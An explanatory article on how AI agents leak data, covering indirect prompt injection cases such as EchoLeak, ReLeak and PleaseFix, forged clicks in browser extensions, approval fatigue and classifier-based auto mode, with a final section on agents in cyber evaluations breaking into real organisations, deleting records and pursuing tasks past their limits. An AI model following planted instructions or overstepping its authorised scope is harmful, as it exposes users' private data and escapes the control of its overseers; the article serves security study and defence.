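# How Autonomy, Memory, Connectivity and Multi-Agent Systems Create New Ways to Steal Data from AI Agents

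## How can an AI agent be made to hand over data?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans and acts through tools to reach a goal, with limited human input. Businesses use agents to sort mail, answer questions about internal documents, write code and handle routine purchases. Most of this work requires access to private data, and the agent also reads text written by strangers, such as incoming email, web pages and shared files. An attacker who cannot log in to a company's systems may therefore still be able to get data out of them by influencing the agent through text it reads. Moving data out of a system to someone not entitled to it is called exfiltration. A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can influence it or get data out of it, and in an agent many of those points are places where text comes in.

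### The parts of an agent, and one request

An AI agent is built around a model, which takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot open a file on its own, so it calls tools, which are functions for tasks such as searching the web, reading a document or sending mail. Memory keeps information for later steps or sessions. The planning loop is the program that connects these parts. It gives the model the state of the task, carries out any tool call the model returns, adds the result and runs the model again until the task is complete. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, lists much the same parts but counts external data sources as a separate one.

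Suppose a project manager asks an office agent what the roofing contractor wants changed, and tells it to draft a reply. Before the model receives the question, the surrounding software assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, perhaps a note from memory that this manager likes short replies, and finally the question. The model first outputs a request to search the mailbox. The software runs the search and adds the matching emails to the prompt, below the question. On the next pass, the model outputs a request for the building schedule, which the software fetches from the company's file store and adds too. On the third pass, the model writes the draft.

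That accumulating text is the model's context. The developer and the manager each wrote some of it, a colleague wrote the schedule, and the contractor, who does not work for the company, wrote the emails. The outside text entered when the mailbox search returned its results. Anyone with the manager's address could have added text this way, without breaking in, by sending a message that matched the search. Web pages, calendar invitations and other people's documents also enter the context when a tool fetches them.

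### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Most software is built to keep commands separate from data. A database, for example, executes a query but only stores a customer's name. Language models have no such separation. David C wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'". A token is a word or part of a word, and the model predicts each one from all the tokens before it, whoever wrote them.

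Developers try to separate outside text from instructions by wrapping it in delimiters, labeling it as tool output and adding a warning in plain language. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls these useful engineering practices that "do not create a hard security boundary".

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) offers some evidence of what goes wrong inside the model. The experimenters wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags, such as the tag for a user's message or the one for the model's own reasoning. They built probes, which read the model's internal state, to detect which tag a passage carried. Because the wording was the same under every tag, the probes could pick up only the effect of the tag. The experimenters found that a passage's style affects the same internal features as its tag,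 and that style overrides the tag when the two conflict. A planted sentence written the way users write therefore registers in the model as a user's sentence, whatever its tag.

Could better training remove the problem? Not completely, in models of the usual design, according to a proof by Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. Part of the proof concerns how well anything could work out, from the model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is

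P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two sets of representations differ. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, the best possible judge still gets one case in twenty wrong. At the entrance to the model the two sets must overlap, because the word "please" becomes the same string of numbers whether a manager or a stranger typed it. Deeper in, where the surrounding words have altered each representation, the overlap is an assumption of the proof. A further step is that training covers a finite number of examples, while an attacker has an endless supply of ways to encode the same content.

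The proof by Pant and colleagues rules out a guarantee that a model's decisions about tools, refusals and memory will stay the same when the same content arrives in a different encoding. It doesn't estimate how often a particular model will fail. The requirement is also modest, since a model that consistently obeyed every stranger's email would meet it. The proof exempts designs whose structure enforces separation, such as separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, or an outside program that decides which tool calls go ahead. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a way to build some separation into the model by rotating the numbers that represent data, so that a word is represented differently as data than as an instruction. Models with this change separated the two better even without special safety training. The change probably reduces the risk more than it creates a boundary, since both kinds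 of text still end up in one model.

Perfectly separating instructions from data might not be desirable. An agent using an unfamiliar service, for example, reads the documentation and follows it. Researchers from Google, the University of California San Diego, NVIDIA and elsewhere point out in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) that much of agents' usefulness comes from taking up new instructions partway through a task, and that no deterministic mechanism exists for deciding when this is safe. They advise treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and enforcing security outside the model.

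### Indirect prompt injection

An attacker can plant instructions in content that an agent reads, which the agent then follows as if its user had given them. This is called indirect prompt injection. In David C's example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's screening system to approve it. The applicant can do this without an account on that system.

The term prompt injection dates from 2022 and at first mostly referred to users typing malicious prompts into a chatbot themselves. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker is someone other than the user. They built a mock assistant on OpenAI's models with tools for search, email, an address book and a simple memory. Every tool returned prepared content, so no real system was at risk. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's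 search chatbot, on web pages stored on their own machines.

In one Bing Chat session, hidden text on a page led the chatbot to coax a user, who was playing a journalist, into giving a name. The chatbot then offered a link that would have passed the name on. The hidden text specified only the goal, and the chatbot came up with the flattery it used on the user. Bing Chat at the time cut off users who typed in known tricks of this kind, but the same tricks worked when the chatbot read them on a page. In the mock assistant, planted instructions spread by email to the user's contacts. In a separate test, planted instructions survived a reset because the assistant had written them into its memory.

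These demonstrations used 2023 models and reported no success rates, and the one against a code-completion tool was much less effective in larger projects. Data theft was still first on the list of threats, which included an email attack on an assistant that reads mail and has access to personal data. Two years later, researchers found that a version of this attack worked on a commercial product.

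### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their mailbox, files, internal sites and chat history. Researchers at Aim Labs, then part of the firm Aim Security, discovered that an outsider could make it leak data by sending an email. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is their own account of it.

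Anything in Copilot's context could have leaked: the chat history, any documents Copilot had fetched for the user, and details such as user and company names. This was less than full access to the company's files, but an attacker could steer Copilot towards the most sensitive material in its context.

The victim did not have to open the email or click on anything. The message sat in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question and the search pulled it into the context along with legitimate material. When the answer appeared, the chat window automatically loaded an outside image, and the request for that image carried the data out. Although the attack is called "zero-click", the threat model in Reddy and Gujral's case study *EchoLeak* (2025) includes an employee who uses Copilot at least occasionally, a condition that paying customers easily meet.

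Microsoft had three safeguards, each with a gap: a classifier meant to catch planted instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a browser rule about where images could come from. The classifier's failure matters most here, because the email looked like instructions to its human recipient. Ravia considers such a message inherently difficult to detect, which is understandable because so much office mail tells people what to do.

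Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and the flaw became public on 11 June. Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and marks it as not exploited. It states that Microsoft had fully mitigated the vulnerability and that customers did not need to act. Reddy and Gujral mention changes that strip certain links and images from incoming mail, and a reported option to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. They also call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" for data theft in a production system. "Weaponized" is a strong word here, because EchoLeak was a proof of concept and there are no reports that it was used to steal customer data.

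### The lethal trifecta

EchoLeak was not the first leak of its type. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), written five days after EchoLeak was disclosed, lists it among seventeen cases going back to April 2023. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, defines the lethal trifecta as the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. He argues that an attacker can easily trick any agent that has all three.

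EchoLeak depended on the combination of private data, outside email and a way to send data out. Without the private data, the outsider's email could still have misled Copilot, but the answer would have contained nothing worth stealing. Without the outside email, Copilot would still have had the files and the image loading, but no planted instruction to connect them. Without a way to send data out, the model might still have followed the email's instructions fully and put the secrets in its answer, but only an employee already entitled to see them would have seen it.

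Removing any one part blocks this route to theft, but it does not stop a planted instruction from deleting a file or falsifying a summary. The parts are also hard to remove in practice. Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot could not send email on its own, so a designer checking its list of tools might well have concluded that the third part, an exit for the data, was missing. The data could still leave through the chat window. Willison counts web requests, images and even links for the user to click as exits, and describes the possibilities as almost limitless. Cutting off the private data or the incoming mail is more certain to work, but it also removes most of the reason for having the assistant, and vendors have usually closed the exit instead.

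### Whose access does the agent use?

A company sets up a calendar bot to arrange meetings and, to save trouble, lets it read everyone's calendar in full. A trainee who cannot open the finance director's calendar may, with a well-worded request, get the bot to list the director's appointments, including a meeting with insolvency lawyers, for them. The bot is then a confused deputy, a trusted program tricked into using its own privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs, so the bot would read the calendar of the person asking and, for everyone else, see at most whether they are free. ASD's ACSC uses a calendar bot with too much access as an example of organisations granting excessive permissions at the design stage.

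Ordinary least privilege would not have prevented EchoLeak, because Copilot could read what the employee could read, and the outsider used that access. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" and objects that an email from outside the organisation should never have been able to reach internal data through the model. Under a stricter rule, which David C credits to an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, a model's privileges drop to those of any party whose text it processes. Copilot would then have lost access to internal files as soon as a stranger's email entered the context. But an employee who wanted a supplier's offer compared with the internal budget would have to do it by hand.

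### Why one patch does not close the hole

*CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, classifies EchoLeak as command injection, a category that long predates language models. David C thinks a closely related comparison, to SQL injection, is dangerous. In SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands into an input such as a web form, and the database runs them. The fix is the parameterised query, in which the program passes the command and the user's input to the database separately, and the database never treats the input as a command. Once a developer has rewritten a query this way, it is no longer vulnerable to SQL injection, whatever anyone types. The industry took a long time to make this change everywhere. Attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, and are now rare on websites.

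Buffer overflows, in which a program ends up running an attacker's data as code, have no such clean remedy. They needed roughly three decades of layered defences, by Pant and colleagues' count, but a programmer who finds a faulty routine can still remove the cause by correcting it. Microsoft's EchoLeak fix blocked the ways in and out that Aim Labs had found, but it could not remove the cause, because the model behind Copilot still had no firm division between an employee's question and a stranger's text. David C expects that prompt injection may never have a full remedy like the one for SQL injection, and advises organisations to limit the likelihood and the damage. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he adds, it may be a poor use for a language model.

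Later flaws in Copilot fit this view. In June 2026 the security firm Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, which could have exposed emails, calendar entries and indexed files after one click, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that in August Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, another chain of flaws that could leak data, and that Microsoft patched it on its servers.

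On 3 December 2026, the team that had found EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, published three more zero-click flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name ReLeak. Again, an unopened email was enough. The data could leave through an image address, a link to a saved file or a piece of code, and Microsoft closed the three paths on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Researchers developed the attacks, and Cato knows of no real ones, although the headline of Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) refers to hackers and a campaign. Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made", as quoted in Faisal's *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (2026).

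ReLeak used the same way in as EchoLeak. Well over a year after the first fix, a stranger's email could still reach the model's context and redirect it, so the researchers only had to find new ways to get data out. This is more telling than the run of flaws in one product, which proves little by itself. Web browsers need constant patching too, and researchers tend to look where they have found flaws before.

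### Four trends

Copilot was a fairly simple target for EchoLeak. It answered when someone asked, fetched documents and wrote text. Newer agents do more. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a list of risks from a security non-profit, puts EchoLeak under "agent goal hijack" and has separate entries for poisoned memory, compromised tools and other components, and insecure messages between agents.

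Four trends are behind the change. With greater autonomy, an agent's planning loop runs longer and takes more actions before a person looks at the result. Persistent memory, which is information an agent stores in one session and retrieves in later ones, can let planted text outlast the conversation that brought it in. More connections give agents more tools, many of them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling tools offered by other programs. A single new tool can supply private data, outside text and a way to send data out. When agents work together, the model's context includes output from other agents alongside the user's request, and one of those agents may have just read a stranger's email.

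## What changes when agents act without asking?

The office agent in the roofing example only drafted its reply, so the project manager could read it before the contractor did. If the agent could send mail on its own, the manager might not see the reply until the contractor answered it. If the contractor's email had contained a planted instruction to attach the project budget, and the agent had followed it, the budget would have been sent before the manager could intervene.

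Many products fall between these two. Until August 2026, Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file, which could mean hundreds of requests a day. In *Running auto mode in production*, a post for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) writes that the person reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run in parallel.

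Longer chains of action also make each approval less informative. Suppose a user tells an agent that salary figures must stay inside the company. The agent copies a salary table into a summary and, an hour later, shares the summary with a supplier. Each action looks harmless on its own, but together they break the rule. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) concerns this problem. A user who approves actions one at a time cannot catch it, and someone with a full log can find it only by reconstructing the sequence. Denying a request may not stop the agent either. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, agents are designed to look for another path after a denial.

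Many users grant standing permissions instead of answering each request. In figures Anthropic published in August, 62% of Claude Code users had either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. About half of active command-line users had written their own rules for shell commands, and many of these rules were very broad. Permission to run any Python program, for example, in practice lets the agent do almost anything. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" reduces fatigue but silently widens what the user trusts. A permission granted for a harmless task still applies when the agent later reads a stranger's email.

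### Why people approve almost everything

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The rates alone don't prove it, since most prompts probably concern routine commands that a careful user would accept too. Users did reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, although a rejection may only mean that the user wanted the work done differently.

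In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue cannot be the whole explanation, because most testers did not refuse the command even early in a session. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so the experiment may understate how careful people are at work.

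Even when an agent asks for approval, the prompt may not show enough for the user to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists weak user review as a factor in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them, users had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Prompts typically show a command but not its effect. For instance, a user can't tell from a script's name which files the script will read or where it will send them.

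Describing an agent's actions in plainer language may not be enough to stop people from approving actions they didn't ask for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and every prompt described the action in everyday language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. People who decided on each action separately still approved 40% of the overreaching actions. Of the 34 people in that group, 12 let the agent read private messages and 12 let it read recent bank transactions.

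These people saw only 18 prompts, which took a little over two minutes in all, so they were hardly exhausted. They may have found the extra actions helpful, since the agent proposed reading the bank records to help with the trip budget. No real accounts were at stake. The study also had no attacker, but an attacker's planted instruction could lead the agent to make a request that looks just as helpful.

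Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. That rate is inflated because people who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts about it. Even counting everyone in the group, 19 of 35 let the agent read private messages, compared with 12 of 34 people who had set no rules. Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment, so the comparison between groups is weaker than the finding that people often approve these actions.

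A prompt can also come from an agent that an attacker already controls. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with agents they had compromised, such as a mail agent that stole information and deleted the evidence. Only 8.6% noticed the deception, and technical experts did worse in some scenarios. The researchers suggest that people who have delegated a task tend to focus on getting it done and forget to ask whether it is safe. Security warnings often made participants trust the agent more. The effective warnings interrupted the work and were easy to check.

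Better prompts may therefore recover some of the loss. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested a review screen that restates what the user wanted and shows the combined consequence of the actions so far. People who used it decided faster and made fewer unsafe approvals than people given a log with the same evidence. The sample was too small to estimate the difference in approvals precisely.

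### Browser agents use the user's own logins

A browser agent reads web pages, clicks, types and moves between sites on the user's behalf. Other agents need a separate connector to access each outside service, such as a mailbox or database. A browser agent can work without connectors because the user has already logged in. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* presents this as an advantage because the agent can reach internal dashboards, old systems and supplier portals that have no connector.

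When an agent works in a browser where the user is already logged in, a thief who manipulates it does not need the user's password. The agent's requests reach a bank or mail provider through the user's own session, so the provider cannot easily tell whether the user or the agent made them. Browsers have a same-origin policy, which stops code on one website from reading data on another, but it does not stop an agent from reading mail in one tab and typing into a form in the next. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a demonstration against Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the AI search company Perplexity. The security team at Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed that hidden text on a page could get Comet to fetch one-time passwords from the user's email when the user had only asked for a summary of the page.

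*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) points out that every page is both where the agent acts and part of the text it reasons from. An attacker who controls the page can make the agent misidentify a button without changing what a person would see. If an approval prompt then repeats the agent's description of the button, the user relies on the attacker's label when approving the action.

Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, repeated that he expects the whole concept of an agentic browser extension to be "fatally flawed" and impossible to build safely. Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, says companies tend to conflate programming errors, which vendors can fix, with the authority an agent has while it works, which no patch changes. Two disclosures from 2026 involve both problems.

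### PleaseFix

Zenity Labs (2026) announced PleaseFix, a family of flaws in browser agents, on 3 March. The name refers to ClickFix, a trick in which attackers persuade people to take harmful steps on their own computers. With PleaseFix, the attacker persuades the agent instead. Zenity, which sells security products for agents, says the flaws affect browsers from several vendors, but both attacks in the announcement were on Comet.

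In the first attack, the planted text was in a calendar invitation. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the agent also read files on the user's computer and sent their contents to the attacker, then gave the user the answer they expected. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* reports that the attack took under a minute and gave full read access to local files, which on many computers would include access keys, source code and tax records. Comet did not sufficiently separate the user's commands from outside text, and it let the agent open local files without the user's approval. Many of the agent's actions would have looked legitimate in a company's logs because the agent was acting as the user.

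The second attack affected people who had let Comet work with a password manager such as 1Password. A hijacked agent could steal individual passwords or take over the user's entire 1Password account. The attack did not need a flaw in 1Password, which was responding to a legitimate session. Comet was the confused deputy, and its privileges included access to the passwords for the user's other accounts.

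Perplexity fixed the problem in its browser before Zenity published, and 1Password confirmed that the root cause was in Comet, not in its own product. Expert Insights' *Perplexity Comet Flaws Let Attackers Hijack AI Browser, Access Password Vaults* (2026) says Perplexity added hard boundaries, which usually means limits that ordinary code enforces whatever the model decides. Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury maintains that PleaseFix "is not a bug" and that the vulnerability is inherent in agents. He seems right about the agent's access to the user's accounts, which, like Copilot's access to mail, is most of the reason for having it. But a browser can keep an agent away from local files and still be useful, so that part was fixable.

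### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

Anthropic's browser extension, then called Claude for Chrome, asked before acting by default but had an optional mode labelled "Act without asking". In April 2026 the security firm LayerX found that another extension in the same browser could give Claude instructions as if it were the user, a flaw it named ClaudeBleed. Anthropic issued a fix on 6 May, which LayerX called partial, according to CyberScoop. After the fix, the extension accepted only nine fixed tasks from outside. Three read the user's Gmail, their latest Google Doc with its comments, and their calendar.

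Manifold Security, another security firm, found that a rogue extension could still start these tasks because Claude for Chrome did not check whether a click came from a person or another program. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) explains that the earlier fix changed which tasks could be requested but not who could request them. The attack only worked if the victim had installed a rogue extension that could run on Claude's website, but many extensions request access to every site.

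The Hacker News (2026) reports that Manifold rated the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 with "Act without asking" switched on. The flaw and the data within reach were the same in both modes. By default, a forged task stopped at an approval box, and the user had to click before Claude could read anything. With "Act without asking" on, the task ran at once. How well the box protects users depends on whether they read it, and a request to look at Gmail is not very suspicious when the user installed the assistant for that purpose. ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks*, which relays a separate analysis by Zenity Labs, warns that users may get used to granting permission without looking closely at the details.

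A second finding was that the extension turned off its own permission checks at start-up. No outsider could reach that setting directly, but a future bug might have exposed it, and forged tasks could then have run silently for every user.

Manifold reported both issues on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and closed both reports. It considered the forged click part of ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". It classed the second issue as informative because only the extension used the setting, for tasks the user had already told it to run unattended. The Hacker News examined the 7 July version, found both mechanisms still there, and knew of no patch as of 14 July.

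Other companies' products have this weakness too. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) reported in September that researchers had used a single extension to hijack AI features in five products, including Chrome, Edge and Comet. Some of the attacks they demonstrated could reach files and browser data.

### Can a model judge better than a tired user?

If users approve nearly everything, no longer asking them may do little harm, and a capable model might detect a suspicious request that they would approve. Anthropic acted on this argument on 14 August 2026, when it began to make "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans. A classifier, a separate model that checks whether an action is safe and matches the user's request, now decides on most risky actions in the user's place. Anthropic has since made the same mechanism the default in Claude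 in Chrome, and in the company's latest tests with all safeguards on, at most 0.3% of attacks on its newer models succeeded.

The strongest evidence is the experiment with the 1,053 testers. The classifier blocked 937 of the same dangerous commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped six that it had let through, so adding a human reviewer would have raised the total from 937 to 943. Anthropic has a commercial interest in long unattended sessions, but the gap between the classifier and the testers is very wide. Its comparison of real sessions is less convincing, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for their riskier work. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, against 2.4% of those in auto mode.

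These results favour using a second model to check the agent's actions rather than trusting the agent to check itself. An agent that has read a planted instruction may already be following it. Anthropic built the classifier to see the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the outside text or the agent's own explanations, so that neither could mislead it. The Comet browser had no such separation in the PleaseFix attack. Zenity Labs observed that it raised internal safety warnings only after the files had left the computer.

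The classifier has trouble judging whether the user has given permission. In the March tests it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts at data theft. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) found a more basic version of this problem in classifiers that read only the incoming message. It tested them on pairs of emails that differed in one clause, where one email in each pair falsely claimed that the user had authorised an action. The classifier Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59 on a widely used scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Nothing in such an email shows whether the claim is true, so a checker needs a record of what the user asked for, and a forged click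 like the one Manifold found can falsify that record too.

In March Anthropic said auto mode was not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review" where the stakes are high, and it still advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves. One compromise is to let the model handle routine actions and send doubtful ones to the user. Yan tested roughly this with a third group. The model flagged all seven out-of-scope actions, along with three legitimate ones, and participants then approved the out-of-scope actions 46% of the time. To prevent data theft, Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to run the command personally or switch auto mode off.

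## Can an agent leak data when nobody attacks it?

An agent can expose private data during ordinary work, without an attacker, because it reads a file it did not need or puts a result where strangers can see it. Screening incoming text for planted instructions won't prevent these leaks, since there are none to find. An accidental leak needs only two of the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, which are access to private data and a way for it to reach outsiders.

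Employees have long leaked data by mistake. McDaniel (2026), in *AI Insider Threat*, notes that the US agencies CISA and NIST define an insider threat by a person's access, regardless of intent. An agent with an employee's access fits this definition even when it is doing what the employee asked.

Accidental leaks also make theft easier. If an agent leaves a password in a public place, anyone who finds it can use it without tricking an agent.

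### Reading more than the task needs

Docker, which makes software for isolating programs, points out that a coding agent usually runs with its user's file permissions and credentials. The agent can therefore read a lot of data unrelated to its task.

*'I leaked secrets'*, a November TechRadar article (Udinmwen, 2026), describes a coding agent that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. The agent then read all of the computer's environment variables, the named settings that programs look up as they run. Developers often keep passwords there, and the agent exposed live passwords and HR system access tokens, which work much like passwords. It also read entire configuration files repeatedly, across ten sessions. Udinmwen writes that agents lack institutional memory and ignore past warnings. An agent that starts each session with an empty context will repeat a mistake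 unless someone has stored the warning where the agent will read it.

TechRadar's tags for the article name NordLayer, which sells network security to businesses, so the account probably comes from a vendor. The headline describes a leak without naming a recipient. Even if no outsider saw the passwords, they may have left the computer, because most coding agents send what they read to a model on the provider's servers. Their safety then depends on the provider. BagheeraAltered (2026) reports in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* that, in a test by the security firm Dragos, third parties used credentials that researchers had planted in prompts to AI services.

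The agent later admitted the leak, which gave the article its title. The admission is weak evidence of why the leak happened, because a model can write a plausible confession without any record of what led to its actions.

### Misjudging who can see the result

In September 2026 the security company Glow reported that coding agents had put more than 13,000 internal images in public repositories on GitHub, a site where developers store and review code. Glow's *PixelLeak* traces each case it investigated to a developer who asked an agent to show that a visual change worked. Reviewers needed screenshots from before and after the change. A person could attach these in a web browser, but the agents worked through typed commands, and GitHub's command-line tool could not attach images until 1 September. Developers had been asking for this feature since 2020, according to The Hacker News' *AI Coding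 Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026). The agents instead put the images in a separate public repository, where anyone could open them, including the reviewers.

At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, the screenshots showed billing records for a utility company. At a financial services firm, they showed an internal treasury console and a withdrawal screen for a named institutional client. Other images showed features weeks or months from release. In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's own username, where the employer's security team was unlikely to look. Glow began notifying organisations on 9 September, and the manufacturer's images were still public when Glow contacted it.

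The workaround became routine at one software vendor. Agents working for several engineers began posting screenshots publicly in early July, and within a week more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill. A skill is a package of instructions that an agent loads for later tasks. The agents uploaded more than a thousand screenshots and recordings. GitHub's change in September removed the original reason for the workaround, but an agent that has saved the old method may keep using it.

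The total is less certain than the individual cases. The Hacker News notes that Glow has not published how it found or counted the images. Glow also sells software that it says can stop agents from leaking images this way. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) gives the number of victims as 343 tech firms, while Glow reports "over 300 organizations", including healthcare and government bodies. At about a third of the organisations, developers were running a small open-source tool that uploads screenshots for code reviews. An agent had found the tool at several large organisations, but developers could also have chosen it themselves. Without a published method, outsiders cannot check how many of the images were public because of an agent's decision. Glow has also not said whether anyone other than its own researchers downloaded them.

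Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code, using the Opus 5 model, on a test version of Minesweeper. In the reasoning Glow quotes, the agent considered whether the reviewers could see the images and how to keep extra files out of the private repository, but did not mention who else could see the images. The agent at the manufacturer did not hold back a billing record, but the test cannot settle whether this agent would have, because its screenshots showed only a game.

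Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) reports that Cyberhaven, a data security company, gave five models simulated publishing tasks. The agents, which had permission to publish outside the company, disclosed confidential information in 87 out of 100 tasks. A vendor's simulation is a poor guide to how often this happens in a real office, but the result suggests that agents with permission to publish can't be relied on to withhold confidential material.

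### Pursuing a task past its limits

On 15 October 2026 CERT-In, India's national cyber agency, warned that AI agents being tested had accessed live systems at Indian organisations. The agents read business records, including personal data and confidential material, according to The Hacker News' *CERT-In Warns AI Agents Accessed Sensitive Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026). None of the organisations noticed, but the AI companies whose models were being tested found the cases in internal reviews and reported them voluntarily.

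CERT-In said this happened because the agents went beyond their assigned tasks, and because the organisations had left credentials exposed and given cloud services excessive permissions. It did not name the AI companies, give the number of organisations affected, or say whether the agents copied or kept any data.

Anthropic has published much more about its own cases, which may overlap with CERT-In's. Its September assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. Each test gave the model a fictional scenario and a secret to retrieve from a target machine. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration it did.

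Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company with a similar name for its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 reached a security vendor's database. An internal research model got into unrelated third-party accounts, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At the time, it considered them closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly referred to the internet as a simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. Biased reasoning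 means interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness is a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through an incident and changed the information it was given. When they gave Mythos 5 clearer evidence that its environment was real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the tool results one at a time, without the task history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. This suggests that the information was clear enough, and that being in the middle of the task affected how the model interpreted it.

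Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. Its instructions did not specify which systems were off limits. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. The internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but it continued in most reruns.

In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about this comparison because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

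These are a company's findings about its own products, but METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has an agreement to investigate the incidents with wide access to records and staff. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack and its usual safeguards are on. That is reasonable for break-ins, but a milder version of the same tendency does occur in ordinary work. The agents in the screenshots study worked around an obstacle in a way their users had not asked for.

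### Configuration or judgement?

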